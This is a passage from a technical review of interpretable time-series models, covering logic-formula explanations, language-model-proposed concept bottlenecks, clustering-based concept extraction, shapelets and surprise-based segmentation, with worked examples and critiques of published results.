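This part uses the input's own robustness, but the November version takes the absolute value. If the other class has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, robustness values of 3 and −1 are both 4 standard deviations from the average, so both score 4, even though the formula is true for the first and false for the second. A small neural network makes the final prediction from these products.

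To explain a prediction, STELLE uses integrated gradients to find the formulas that contributed most. It then adjusts their thresholds, negates any that are false for the signal, simplifies them and joins them with "and". The explanation is true of the signal, but its thresholds may differ from those in the formulas the model used.

### Accuracy and readability

*Guided by Stars* tested STELLE on ten public datasets with several channels each. It averaged 64% accuracy, while one competing method averaged 79%. STELLE was close to the average competitor on easier tasks, such as recognising basic motions (96% against 98%), and well behind on others, such as estimating the concentration of ethanol from spectra (32% against 49%). On a three-class heart-rhythm dataset it slightly beat the average competitor, but its 33% accuracy was no better than guessing. The paper calls these results competitive,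 which seems too favourable.

Across the three datasets the team examined, every explanation of a single prediction excluded all the training signals from other classes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had set the method to put accuracy ahead of brevity, and the method could adjust the thresholds to fit those signals. On the epilepsy dataset, explanations of correct predictions averaged 9 symbols, while explanations of the true class averaged 34 when the prediction was wrong.

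Explanations of whole classes were longer and less accurate. They averaged 102 symbols on the epilepsy dataset, and on the basic motions dataset only 50% of signals satisfied the formula for their own class. STELLE builds these formulas from the true labels of the training signals rather than from the model's predictions. The team did this to capture the classes themselves, but as a result the formulas may not reveal the model's mistakes.

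One of the published explanations is F_[30,40] (x₁ ≥ 2.156), meaning that channel x₁ reaches 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Anyone can check this against the curve, but the formula doesn't identify the movement that caused the reading. Another explanation is x₀ ≤ −1.9464. The paper describes this as the channel staying below the threshold throughout the early part of the signal, but without a time operator the formula applies only to the first reading. Users will probably make similar mistakes, since the system's own designers read this formula too broadly.

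### Concepts proposed by a language model

A language model can propose concepts that people already have names for. In ConceptTS, Jiang and colleagues use a language model to propose concepts before training starts, whereas other methods use one to name features that a network has already learned. The main task in ConceptTS is to predict the hourly concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) in Beijing's air over the next four days.

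The language model's prompt describes the task, the channels and how weather affects pollution in Beijing. It also summarizes the training data instead of including the full dataset. The summary gives overall statistics and a profile of each group of training segments found by a clustering algorithm, such as how far the group's average temperature is from the overall average. This helps the language model choose thresholds that divide the data usefully.

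The language model generates a name, a description and a predicate for each concept. A predicate is a short Python function that returns true or false. The predicate for "cold" might check whether a segment's average temperature is below a certain value. Each predicate must be a single expression without loops. Predicates that describe the forecast period must not refer to PM2.5, since that is what the forecasting model has to predict.

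One request to the language model is enough, because a computer can then run the predicates on the training segments and record a 1 or a 0 for each concept. It also discards concepts that are true too often or too rarely. A predicate that is true for 99.9% of segments, for instance, would give the model almost no information. The prompt already specifies that concepts should hold in 5% to 60% of segments.

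Some concepts describe the past four days, some the whole four-day forecast period, and some a single block within that period. With 50 concepts for each of the 24 blocks and 20 for each of the two longer ranges, the main model computes up to 1,240 concept values for one forecast. Each value has a readable name, but the full list is too long for anyone to take in.

### How ConceptTS limits leakage

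For each concept, the network computes an activation p, its estimated probability that the concept is present. ConceptTS then blends two learned vectors:

concept vector = p · e⁺ + (1 − p) · e⁻

Here e⁺ stands for the concept's presence and e⁻ for its absence. If e⁺ is (2, 0), e⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.75, the concept vector is (1.5, 0.25). Because e⁺ and e⁻ are the same for every input, a concept can contribute information about a particular forecast only through p. This prevents one form of leakage, although p can still carry extra information.

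The training loss adds the forecasting error to the concept errors. It also includes smaller terms that discourage concepts whose activation hardly varies and jumps between blocks. ConceptTS also has a side channel, a few unnamed numbers that go straight from the encoder to the forecast. A penalty with weight α keeps these numbers small.

Jiang and colleagues had tested ProtoTS, an earlier model without such limits. It compares each input with 12 prototypes, each with its own typical forecast curve. The average match scores were all close to 1/12, so they showed very little about any particular input. Most of the useful information reached the forecast through a separate multiplier that users did not see.

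### Accuracy with and without the side channel

At the main monitoring site, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, close to the 12.46 of LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. But these models received the actual weather and levels of other pollutants during the forecast period. The weather could plausibly come from another forecast, but using the other pollutants is harder to justify because they include PM10, which by definition contains PM2.5. When the models had only past data, ConceptTS's error rose to 55.59, within 1 microgram of the two best competitors.

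The 12.71 figure also depends on the side channel. The table gives the errors for different penalties, with and without the side channel.

| Penalty weight α | Error with side channel | Error from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The most accurate version therefore relies heavily on unnamed numbers. The version that really predicts through its concepts has an error of about 15.4, roughly 23% higher than LightGBM's. The higher error may be acceptable in exchange for a readable forecast, but a user has to choose between the two versions.

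ConceptTS did much worse at predicting electricity demand, with more than twice LightGBM's error and a higher error than every other method tested. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the data between training and testing, and to the lack of any concept for daily or yearly cycles. If the concept list omits something important, a bottleneck makes the model less accurate, whereas C-SHAP would not affect the model's accuracy but would give an incomplete explanation.

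### From a name to its use

A name such as "wind rising" can lose its meaning at several points, the first of which is the predicate that defines it. For a short block of readings, ConceptTS's rules define "rising" as a higher average in the second half than in the first. Readings of 1, 5, 7 and 3 count as rising because the halves average 3 and 5, even though the last change is a sharp fall from 7 to 3.

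The network learned concepts about levels almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 for "cold" blocks, but its AUC was only 0.700 for "wind rising" and 0.599 for warming over the whole forecast period, where 0.5 is guessing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low scores to summary statistics that describe shapes badly. Label reuse may also have contributed, because they computed labels once for every six consecutive starting hours. The blocks in this test were six hours long, so a reused label could describe a block that overlapped the intended one by only an hour. Such a label would usually still be right for "cold" but might be wrong for "wind rising". Reuse can't explain the poor result for warming, because a shift of a few hours changes little over the four-day forecast period.

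Even a correctly detected concept may not affect the forecast. Jiang and colleagues list the most active concepts for one test window, including one for wind and pollution moving in opposite directions over the past four days. They present this as a relationship the model has learned and can show to users. But when they replaced all the concepts about the past with their average values, the error rose only from 15.04 to 15.08, compared with 58.24 when they replaced the concepts for the individual blocks. The wind concept therefore probably contributed very little to the forecast, even though it was active.

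Other concepts clearly do influence the forecast. In two test windows, raising the activation of "calm" from 0 to 1 increased the predicted pollution, as it should, because still air lets particles build up. Jiang and colleagues also replaced every activation in the test set with another value, using a version without the side channel:

| Activations | Average error |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 15.37 |
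| Correct labels | 23.33 |
| Random labels | 60.82 |
| Opposite of the correct labels | 99.66 |

The last two rows show that the forecast depends on the activations. The second row is more troubling because correcting every concept made the error 52% larger, when it should have helped or at least done no harm. An expert who used the model as intended, by setting concepts to their true values, might well make its forecasts worse.

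Jiang and colleagues explain that activations between 0 and 1 express degrees, such as "slightly cold" and "very cold", which the labels cannot. If so, the extra information is still about the named concept. The model may also have learned to give less weight to concepts it detects poorly, in which case an exact 0 or 1 would make its predictions worse. But leakage would produce the same result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. One check would be to compare windows with the same temperatures. If their "cold" activations still differed in a way that predicted pollution, the activations would contain information about something other than cold.

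## Concepts found by clustering a model's activations

Clustering a network's activations doesn't require a list of concepts, so it can reveal cues that nobody thought to label, define with a formula or describe to a language model.

*MEME* (2020) applied the idea to recurrent networks by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on their hidden states. It named each cluster after its most common class, because typical examples seemed unlikely to explain such clusters for data with several channels. These names explain little, because saying that the network predicted "walk" while in a "walk" state is nearly circular.

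ECLAD-ts, the 2025 method by Holzapfel and colleagues, instead shows where in a signal each cluster occurs. It explains convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal in layers, each processing the previous layer's output. The researchers adapted it from ECLAD, a method for images. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues used ECLAD in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) to check classifiers for textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar panels.

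### From activations to clusters

ECLAD-ts finds and marks its concepts in five steps:

1. Record the activations of several layers for each signal. Earlier layers tend to respond to short details and later ones to longer stretches.
2. Stretch each layer's activations to the length of the signal by linear interpolation, because some networks shorten the series as they process it.
3. Join all the activations at time step t into one list of numbers, the descriptor d(t). Four layers with 32 units each give 128 numbers per time step.
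4. Cluster the descriptors from many signals with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each descriptor to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its descriptors. The algorithm works through the data in small batches to save memory.
5. Mark where each cluster c occurs, using a mask m_c(t) that is 1 if c has the nearest centre to d(t) and 0 otherwise.

This invented example uses a signal with five readings and a network with one unit in each of two layers. The later layer produces only three values, 0, 2 and 0, which interpolation expands to five. The last row is for scoring the clusters.

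| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layer, stretched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster | A | A | B | A | A |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

With two clusters, k-means puts the third time step in its own cluster because its descriptor, (4, 2), is far from the others.

ECLAD-ts assigns each time step to exactly one cluster. If a signal oscillates while it rises, the method can't mark the same step as both "oscillating" and "rising". It has to use one label or form a separate cluster for the combination. Holzapfel and colleagues leave combined and correlated concepts to future work.

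### Scoring a cluster

To score the clusters, ECLAD-ts first reduces the network's outputs, one for each class, to a single number that measures how far apart they are:

g(y) = √( Σ_i Σ_j (y_i − y_j)² )

Outputs of 3 and 1 give √8, or about 2.8, while outputs of 2 and 2 give 0. Posada-Moreno and colleagues introduced g to save computation. The original ECLAD evaluated the network once for every combination of concept and class, so ten concepts and three classes required 30 evaluations per image. With g, one evaluation is enough, but the score then shows only how well a concept separates the classes, not which class it favors.

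ECLAD-ts calculates how g changes with each reading and adds up these gradients wherever the cluster occurs:

r_(c,p) = Σ_t m_c(t) · ∂g/∂x_(t,p)

Here c is the cluster, p is the channel and x_(t,p) is the reading at time t. The algorithm averages r over the signals that contain the cluster, then divides by the largest absolute average, so scores lie between −1 and 1. In the example, cluster A has a sum of 0.2 and cluster B has 0.6, which become scores of 0.33 and 1. At least one cluster always scores 1 or −1, even if the network is barely sensitive to any of them, so scores from different networks aren't comparable.

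The channel information comes entirely from this scoring step. Each descriptor combines all the channels, so the clusters don't distinguish between them. ECLAD-ts copies each mask once per channel and scores the copies separately. A cluster in the Beijing data might score 0.9 for temperature and 0.1 for wind speed. If the concept is a relation between the two channels, ECLAD-ts scores each channel but not the relation.

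### What a negative score means

*Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD* (Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe, 2024) describes an earlier version that added up the absolute values of the gradients, so no score could be negative. ECLAD-ts keeps the signs. The researchers take a score near 1 to mean that the concept helps the network distinguish the classes, and a score near −1 to mean that it lowers the network's confidence in its answer. A score near 0 means the concept is unimportant.

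The formula doesn't fully support this interpretation, because the gradient measures the effect of raising a signal value, not the effect of the concept being present. Suppose a network recognises a fault by a dip in the signal, and its outputs move further apart as the dip deepens. Raising the values in the dip would make it shallower and bring the outputs closer together, so the gradients are negative. The dip would get a negative score even though it makes the network confident.

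Gradients can also cancel out. If a network detects a jump by subtracting the readings before it from the readings after it, the gradients are negative before the jump and positive after it, so a cluster covering both sides would score about 0. Multiplying each gradient by the reading's distance from a baseline, as integrated gradients does, would reduce both problems but would require choosing a baseline.

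### Receptive fields and MultiVISION

Younis, Zerr and Ahmadi (2022), in *Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, proposed MultiVISION, a method for extracting concepts from convolutional networks for time series. It uses the network's activity to select pieces of the signal, then clusters them. Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi (2023), in *MTS2Graph*, describe a closely related procedure. They find the most active 5% of units in each filter's output, cut out each unit's receptive field (the stretch of input that can affect it), and cluster these patches by shape.

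This works only if the patches are much shorter than the signal. For filters that move one step at a time, Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, give the length of the receptive field as

1 + Σ_i (k_i − 1)

where k_i is the filter length in layer i. Two layers with filters of length 3 have a receptive field of 5 steps. InceptionTime, a widely used time-series classifier, applies filters of several lengths in each block, the longest with 40 steps. Holzapfel and colleagues give a receptive field of 343 steps for a version with ten blocks. They don't show the calculation, but nine blocks with filters of length 39 would give 1 + 9 × 38 = 343, which fits the layer they examined, at the entrance to the tenth block.

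The knee windows have only 90 readings, so a patch of 343 steps would contain the whole window. Clustering the patches would group whole windows without showing which part of a window mattered. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude that MultiVISION is unusable for some deep networks.

This claim seems too strong, because the receptive field is smaller in earlier layers. By the same calculation, it is only 77 steps at the input to the third block. Younis and colleagues extract patterns from every layer, but Holzapfel and colleagues tested MultiVISION on one late layer of each network. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that showing only a meaningful part of the receptive field might make the method work.

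Large receptive fields also affect ECLAD-ts. A descriptor belongs to one time step, but its activations can depend on readings more than 150 steps away. ECLAD-ts can still locate patterns because convolution applies the same filters at every position. If a bump occurs ten steps later, the activity it causes also moves about ten steps. A mark therefore shows where the network's activity is distinctive, which is usually, but not necessarily, near the cause.

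### ConceptSHAP

Another competitor, ConceptSHAP, came from work on images and text by Yeh, Kim and colleagues, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The method learns a set of directions in a layer's activations, each standing for one concept. A small added network tries to rebuild the activations from the concept values, and the rest of the original network predicts from the rebuilt activations. Training favors concepts that preserve the correct predictions, differ from one another and match their nearest examples closely.

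This gives a direct measure of coverage:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is 96% accurate, predictions from the concepts alone are 73% accurate, and guessing is 50% accurate, then completeness is (0.73 − 0.50)/(0.96 − 0.50), or 0.5. Shapley values then divide this score among the concepts.

ECLAD-ts has no such measure. In the framework of Kůr and colleagues, a decoder rebuilding the activations from k-means clusters would return each cluster's centre and lose any differences between the descriptors in that cluster. Holzapfel and colleagues report neither the size of this loss nor how well the clusters alone would reproduce the network's predictions.

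### Tests with planted patterns

Nobody knows exactly which patterns a trained network has learned, so Holzapfel and colleagues made artificial signals in which they knew what separated the classes:

| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticL2 | A short planted pattern | No planted pattern | None | Square wave and noise |
| SyntheticL4 | An upward bump | A downward bump | None | Sine wave and noise |
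| SyntheticLm | A pattern in channel 0 | A pattern in channel 1 | Neither pattern | Sine wave in channel 0, random smooth curve in channel 1, and noise |

They trained InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 on each dataset with ten random seeds, 90 networks in total. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. They then compared ECLAD-ts with MultiVISION, ConceptSHAP and the original ECLAD, with 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts.

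Two measures compared the extracted concepts with the planted patterns. The first, representation correctness, measures whether the concepts are in the right places. A concept counts as aligned if the distance between its mask and a planted pattern's mask is at most 20% of the maximum. The score is the negative of the aligned concepts' average distance, so 0 is perfect, and a method with no aligned concepts gets −0.2.

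Importance correctness measures whether the right concepts get high importance scores. It is the average score of the aligned concepts minus the average score of the others, with the result divided by the highest score. For example, if the aligned concepts score 1 and 0.6 and the others score 0.2 and 0, importance correctness is (0.8 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.7.

On SyntheticL2, both ECLAD methods located the patterns more accurately than the other methods. MultiVISION found only the background. ConceptSHAP did well with InceptionTime, but only because its masks often covered whole signals from one class, which happened to match the uninterrupted background. On SyntheticL4, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION scored −0.2 every time. On SyntheticLm, only ECLAD-ts produced aligned concepts.

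The design of ECLAD-ts gave it an advantage on SyntheticLm. The original ECLAD found the same patterns at the right times but marked both channels. ECLAD-ts copies every mask for each channel, so if the timing is right, one copy is automatically in the right channel. The harder task is to score that copy higher than the other one, which ECLAD-ts did for both patterns in the DenseNet121 example that the researchers show.

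ECLAD-ts also had the highest importance correctness on all three datasets. On the two single-channel datasets, it uses the same clusters as ECLAD, so the improvement must come from the new score. However, a negative score for an unaligned concept can raise importance correctness even when the network is sensitive to that concept. If the two unaligned concepts in the example had scores of −1 and 0, the measure would rise from 0.7 to 1.3, although the network would be highly sensitive to a concept that should not matter. Holzapfel and colleagues don't mention taking absolute values to prevent this.

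The competing methods may also have done badly partly because of how the researchers ran them. ECLAD-ts used four or five layers of each network, while ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION used one. For MultiVISION, the researchers kept only the most active 1% of units, grouped them with k-means and used a concept's frequency in each class as its importance.

ConceptSHAP did not converge on coherent scores for several seeds and numbers of concepts. Holzapfel and colleagues explain that one concept is enough to solve these simple tasks, so removing any one of several redundant concepts does not reduce accuracy. Shapley values can normally handle this redundancy because the first sufficient concept in each ordering gets the credit. But the researchers used only 20 rounds of random sampling. If each round draws one ordering of 20 equally good concepts, each concept comes first once on average, so its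 score depends mostly on chance.

### Recognising the background

When Holzapfel and colleagues used ECLAD-ts to explain a ResNet18 with 100% validation accuracy on SyntheticL2, the most important concept was the uninterrupted background. ECLAD-ts also found clusters for the planted pattern, the obvious feature for separating the classes, but gave them lower scores. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a shortcut, mainly checking whether anything interrupted the square wave.

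An InceptionTime network trained on SyntheticL4 behaved similarly. It relied mainly on whether the downward bump was present, rather than on both bumps equally, and recognised the other class by a background without that bump. This is enough for perfect accuracy, because every signal has one bump or the other.

Accuracy can't reveal this kind of shortcut while new signals resemble the training data. In SyntheticL2, an interruption always means the planted pattern is present. In a factory, a loose cable could also interrupt the wave, and a network that checks only for interruptions would wrongly report the pattern.

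A hand-built list of concepts could easily omit the background. Someone using TCAV would probably collect examples of the planted pattern, because people tend to look for events rather than their absence. The test would probably show that the pattern mattered, which is true but incomplete. Holzapfel and colleagues had already anticipated this shortcut in SyntheticL2, listing the uninterrupted background as a second possible cue. SyntheticL4 is a better example of an omission, since they had listed only the two bumps.

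The evidence for the shortcut depends on the importance scores, which favor concepts that cover more of the signal. ECLAD-ts adds up gradients over time steps without dividing by the number of steps. A background that covers 80 steps with a gradient of 0.02 each has a sum of 1.6, while a pattern that covers 10 steps with a gradient of 0.1 each has a sum of 1, even though each of the pattern's readings has five times the influence. A background score can still be meaningful, since random positive and negative gradients would mostly cancel. The researchers could have confirmed the shortcut by interrupting the wave with a different pattern and checking whether the network still predicted class 0, but they report no such test.

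### Hand gestures and a metal press

Holzapfel and colleagues also tested the methods on real recordings where they considered the important regions known. In the GunPoint data, a person who draws a gun makes an extra lifting movement before the hand reaches its highest position. Without a gun, the hand tends to overshoot as it comes down. An InceptionTime network distinguished the two movements with 96.6% accuracy. Both ECLAD methods found concepts for these movements, while ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION marked areas too broad to interpret.

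In the 2024 version, the researchers extracted ten concepts from a 20-block network that was 97.5% accurate on the same data. The most important was the smooth curve just after the main peak, which the method found even when its position varied. The concepts also helped explain a false positive. One concept was correct for the signal, but two others that should have been present were missing, and the curve after the peak counted towards the wrong answer.

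The metal-press data, called P2S, come from *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024). A sensor recorded the force during each stroke of a press that shapes sheet metal into parts. The data contain 2,264 strokes from 12 runs, with one normal and one defective run at each of six speeds from 80 to 225 strokes per minute. In the defective runs, engineers changed the springs that hold the sheet in place, which made the parts tear.

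An InceptionTime network classified the strokes with 99.7% accuracy. ECLAD-ts separated the slopes of the force curve from the hollow in the middle and gave the slopes of one class a very high score. Holzapfel and colleagues say that experts consider the beginning and end of the slopes before the hollow the most significant part. For one misclassified stroke, ECLAD-ts showed that the network had mistaken a slope for one from the other class.

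Kraus and colleagues describe what appear to be the same sections of the curve as a possible source of error. The force rises steadily from when a plate presses down on the sheet until the punch begins to shape it. An expert marked both ends of this rise as varying with the speed of the press, which does not affect the quality of the parts. To test whether speed could mislead a network, they trained one on slow normal runs and fast defective ones. It was only 66% accurate on the remaining runs, compared with 95% for a network trained on normal and defective runs at the same speeds.

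The two papers can both be right, because a slope might change with both speed and defects. Holzapfel and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation, but they don't say whether they kept all the strokes from a run in the same part. If strokes from every run were in both parts, the network could not have inferred the label from speed alone, since each speed has a normal and a defective run. It could still have learned to recognise individual runs, each of which has only one label. ECLAD-ts can show that the network uses the slopes, but not whether they would still indicate a defect in a new run.

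ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION again marked mostly background. Large receptive fields explain this less convincingly here, because each stroke in the published data has 4,096 readings. If Holzapfel and colleagues kept that length, a patch of 343 steps would cover about 8% of a stroke.

### How many clusters

All the methods in the comparison were sensitive to their settings, especially the number of concepts. K-means may combine a planted pattern with its surroundings if there are too few clusters, or split one bump into a rise, a peak and a fall, each with its own score, if there are too many. Holzapfel and colleagues included all five numbers of concepts in their overall measurements, but chose the number for their examples by visual inspection, to make them representative. Someone explaining a new network has no planted patterns to check against, and could easily keep trying different numbers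 until a familiar shape appears. Comparing the rebuilding error for different numbers of clusters would be a less subjective way to choose, though a small error would not make the clusters easier to name.

A network can reach perfect accuracy while ignoring one of the planted patterns, as the SyntheticL4 network apparently did with the upward bump. A correct explanation of that network would give the bump a low score, but this would count as a mistake under importance correctness. Averages over many networks therefore reflect both how the networks solved the task and how well ECLAD-ts explained them.

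All the planted patterns were short and local. The researchers found that complex features were hard to display even when ECLAD-ts extracted them. A bump is easy to highlight on a curve, but if a cluster corresponds to a rhythm, the highlighting may cover most of the signal, and the viewer has to work out whether the network responds to the rhythm's speed, size or regularity.

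## Concepts learned together with their segment boundaries

ECLAD-ts clusters single time steps, which suits a bump better than a pattern that unfolds over time. Other methods learn whole segments and explain a prediction by the segments a series contains, but they must still determine where each segment begins and ends. ConceptTime (Abeywickrama et al., 2026) uses one forecasting model both to divide a signal into segments and to describe each segment.

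### Shapelets

Ye and Keogh (2009), in *Time Series Shapelets*, defined a shapelet as the piece of a training series that best separates the classes. In their main example, they turned the outlines of leaves into series of numbers to distinguish stinging nettles from false nettles. The algorithm slides a candidate shapelet along each outline and records the distance at the best-matching position. The best candidate covered the place where the stem joins the leaf, and any outline within a distance of 5.1 from it counted as false nettle. Stinging nettles differ there in that the stem meets the leaf at almost 90 degrees. Ye and Keogh could put this difference into words because each stretch of the series corresponds to a visible part of a leaf, which isn't true of a vibration signal.

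The search is slow. A dataset of 200 series with 275 readings each has 7,480,200 candidates, and testing them all would take about three days without shortcuts. Grabocka and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Time-Series Shapelets*, replaced the search with gradient descent, which adjusts the values of the shapelets directly. Lipiński, in the lecture notes *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, gives the distance between a series x and a shapelet s of length L as

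distance = minimum over positions j of (1/L) · Σ_l (x_(j+l−1) − s_l)²

For example, the shapelet 1, 2, 1 fits into the series 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 at three positions, with mean squared differences of 2, 1/3 and 2. Its distance to the series is the smallest of these, 1/3. A classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of such distances, one for each shapelet. Training adjusts the weights and the shapelets together, using a smooth approximation of the minimum.

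Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, point out that learned shapelets separate the classes but often look unlike any piece of the data. They trained a second network to distinguish shapelets from real pieces of the data, and adjusted the shapelets so that this network would classify them as real.

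A shapelet shared by a whole dataset can also fit an individual series badly. *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) therefore cuts each series where its statistical behaviour changes and trains a network to select the segments that help predict the label. The classifier receives only those segments, with the rest of the series set to zero. Clustering the selected segments then gives shapelets for the whole dataset. The researchers report better accuracy than earlier shapelet methods across 158 public datasets. However, INSHAPE fixes the boundaries before it learns which segments to select.

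### Prototypes and codebooks

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing similar cases. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Qu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network to turn each sequence into a list of numbers e, and scores its similarity to a prototype p as exp(−‖e − p‖²). Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Suppose a heartbeat is 0.6 from one prototype of an abnormal beat and 1.1 from another. The similarities are 0.70 and 0.30, so weights of 2 and 1 give "abnormal" a score of 1.7. Every few rounds of training, the algorithm moves each prototype to the nearest training sequence, so users see real cases.

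The sum is easy to follow, but the network determines what counts as similar. Two recordings might be close because of their rhythm or because of their average level, and a user who sees both curves can't tell which. Ming and colleagues tested their prototypes with human participants, but they used customer reviews, which anyone can read.

*ProtoTSNet* (2025) compares parts of a series rather than the whole series, so an explanation takes the form "this subsequence resembles that part of a training example". This shows which parts match, but not why. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) reports the same limitation in its own model, where the extraction of features from the signal remains implicit.

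A codebook is a fixed list of learned codes, and the model represents each piece of signal by the nearest code. *Abstracted Shapes as Tokens* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQShape, a model with a codebook of 512 shape codes. A decoder converts each code into a curve. VQShape describes a piece by its shape code, average level, scale, starting point and length, so an adult and a child making the same gesture can share a code even if one movement is larger and slower.

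To classify a series, VQShape can count how often each code occurs and treat the counts as concept values. The counts leave out the order, level and scale of the pieces. For the knee recordings, that would remove the two features that C-SHAP found most influential.

### Measuring surprise

ConceptTime groups pieces by how they compare with a forecast, whereas shapelets and shape codes group pieces that look alike. Its forecaster is a small transformer trained on unlabelled signals. At each step, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next reading in every channel. Training also penalises the forecaster if its squared errors don't match the variance it predicts, because σ would otherwise be meaningless. The researchers then freeze the forecaster.

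Surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the reading x that actually follows, leaving out a constant:

surprise = average over channels of ½ · [ln σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

For a single channel, this gives:

| Predicted standard deviation | Surprise with no error | Surprise with an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the first row, an error of 0.5 is five times the predicted standard deviation, so surprise is high. In the second row, the predicted standard deviation is larger, so the same error produces little surprise.

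Averaging can hide an event that affects only one channel. Suppose one of nine channels has a surprise of 10.2 and the other eight have −2.3, the value when a reading matches its forecast. The average is only −0.9. The formula also scores each channel separately, so surprise stays low at the moment when two sensors that normally rise together move in opposite directions, each by an ordinary amount.

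### From surprise to concepts

ConceptTime chooses the segment boundaries with the highest total surprise, subject to limits on segment length. Without these limits, simply choosing the highest values could put several boundaries side by side. It finds the boundaries with dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long signal from the best divisions of its shorter beginnings.

For example, take a nine-step signal that the algorithm must cut into three segments of two to four steps:

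| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The two highest values are at steps 3 and 4, but cutting at both would leave a segment of one step. The best allowed boundaries are at steps 4 and 7, with a total of 10.

The number of segments is fixed in advance, so a calm recording gets as many boundaries as an eventful one. In the experiments, segments had to be 8 to 40 steps long. If these limits also applied to the sleep recordings, which have 100 readings a second, no segment could last longer than 0.4 seconds. A single cycle of a 1 Hz brain wave would then span at least three segments.

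ConceptTime summarises each segment with three groups of numbers:

- The forecast: the average predicted mean and variance of each channel, and the logarithm of the segment's length.
- The forecast errors, divided by σ: eight statistics, such as their main frequency and how often they change sign.
- The surprise: four statistics, such as where in the segment it peaks and how much it varies.

For nine channels, this makes 31 numbers. A Gaussian mixture model, which gives each cluster its own centre and spread, then groups the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A new segment gets a share of every concept, with larger shares for nearer concepts. For example, with two concepts at distances of 1 and 2 and a scaling constant of 1, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. A small transformer predicts the label from the sequence of shares.

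Only this last network trains on labels. Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that the concepts are immune to leakage, because training cannot push label information into them. This removes the cause of leakage in jointly trained bottlenecks. But labels still had some influence on the concepts, because the researchers used validation accuracy to choose the number of segments and the type of summary. Users can see which concepts the classifier received, but they can't easily see how a transformer combined them.

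### Accuracy with all the labels and with 1%

The researchers compared ConceptTime with eleven black-box models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ConceptTime and of the best black-box model in each case.

| Data | ConceptTime, all labels | Best black box, all labels | ConceptTime, 1% of labels | Best black box, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities (UCI-HAR) | 88.9 | 97.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 |
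| Seizures (Epilepsy) | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| Sleep stages (Sleep-EDF) | 78.2 | 85.9 | 70.2 | 79.5 |
| Average of ten UEA datasets | 71.8 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 62.4 |

ConceptTime beat every other interpretable method in the comparison, including the prototype network of Ming and colleagues and VQShape. It beat the black-box models only on the seizure data. That task is relatively easy because it merges four of the five original classes into "no seizure". If the five original classes are equal in size, always answering "no seizure" would be right 80% of the time.

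The results with 1% of labels depend on which examples have labels. In a stricter test, Abeywickrama and colleagues gave every method the same labelled examples. ConceptTime still led on seizures, with 96.6% against 95.3% for the best black-box model. On daily activities, its accuracy fell to 65.7%, while MiniRocket, a fast classifier that applies many simple filters, reached 86.3%. With another random selection of labelled activities, ConceptTime scored 74.6% again.

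Unlabelled data contributed little to accuracy. When the forecaster and the concepts were also learned from only the labelled 1%, accuracy was almost unchanged on seizures (96.2%) and higher on activities (69.2%).

### Whether surprise makes the difference

Cutting the signals into equal lengths reduced accuracy by 3 to 6 points, so adaptive boundaries seem to help. The measure used to place them made little difference. The researchers tried two alternatives to surprise, the uncertainty of each forecast and the change from one forecast to the next. Accuracy differed by at most 1.8 points on any dataset, and each of the three measures was best on one. Forecast uncertainty gave the best result on daily activities, even though it depends only on σ and not on whether the forecast was right.

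On daily activities, summaries containing only the forecast statistics gave 87.7% accuracy, and adding statistics about errors and surprise lowered it to 85.7%. The same addition raised accuracy by 1.6 points on seizures and 0.4 on sleep. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute ConceptTime's success to deviations from the forecast. However, a good forecaster's predicted mean stays close to the signal, so the activity concepts may depend largely on each channel's average level, which reflects posture, as it did in the knee recordings.

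### Transfer between machine conditions

A useful vocabulary of concepts should still work when operating conditions change. The researchers tested this on vibrations from bearings that were healthy or had a damaged inner or outer ring. The data cover four operating conditions, so there are 12 ways to train on one condition and test on another.

| What the researchers retrained for the new condition | Average accuracy (%) |
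|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6 |
| The classifier, with 5% of the new labels | 91.1 |
| The classifier, with 5% of the new labels, and the forecaster, without labels | 94.4 |
| A black-box model (TSLANet), with 5% of the new labels | 90.8 |

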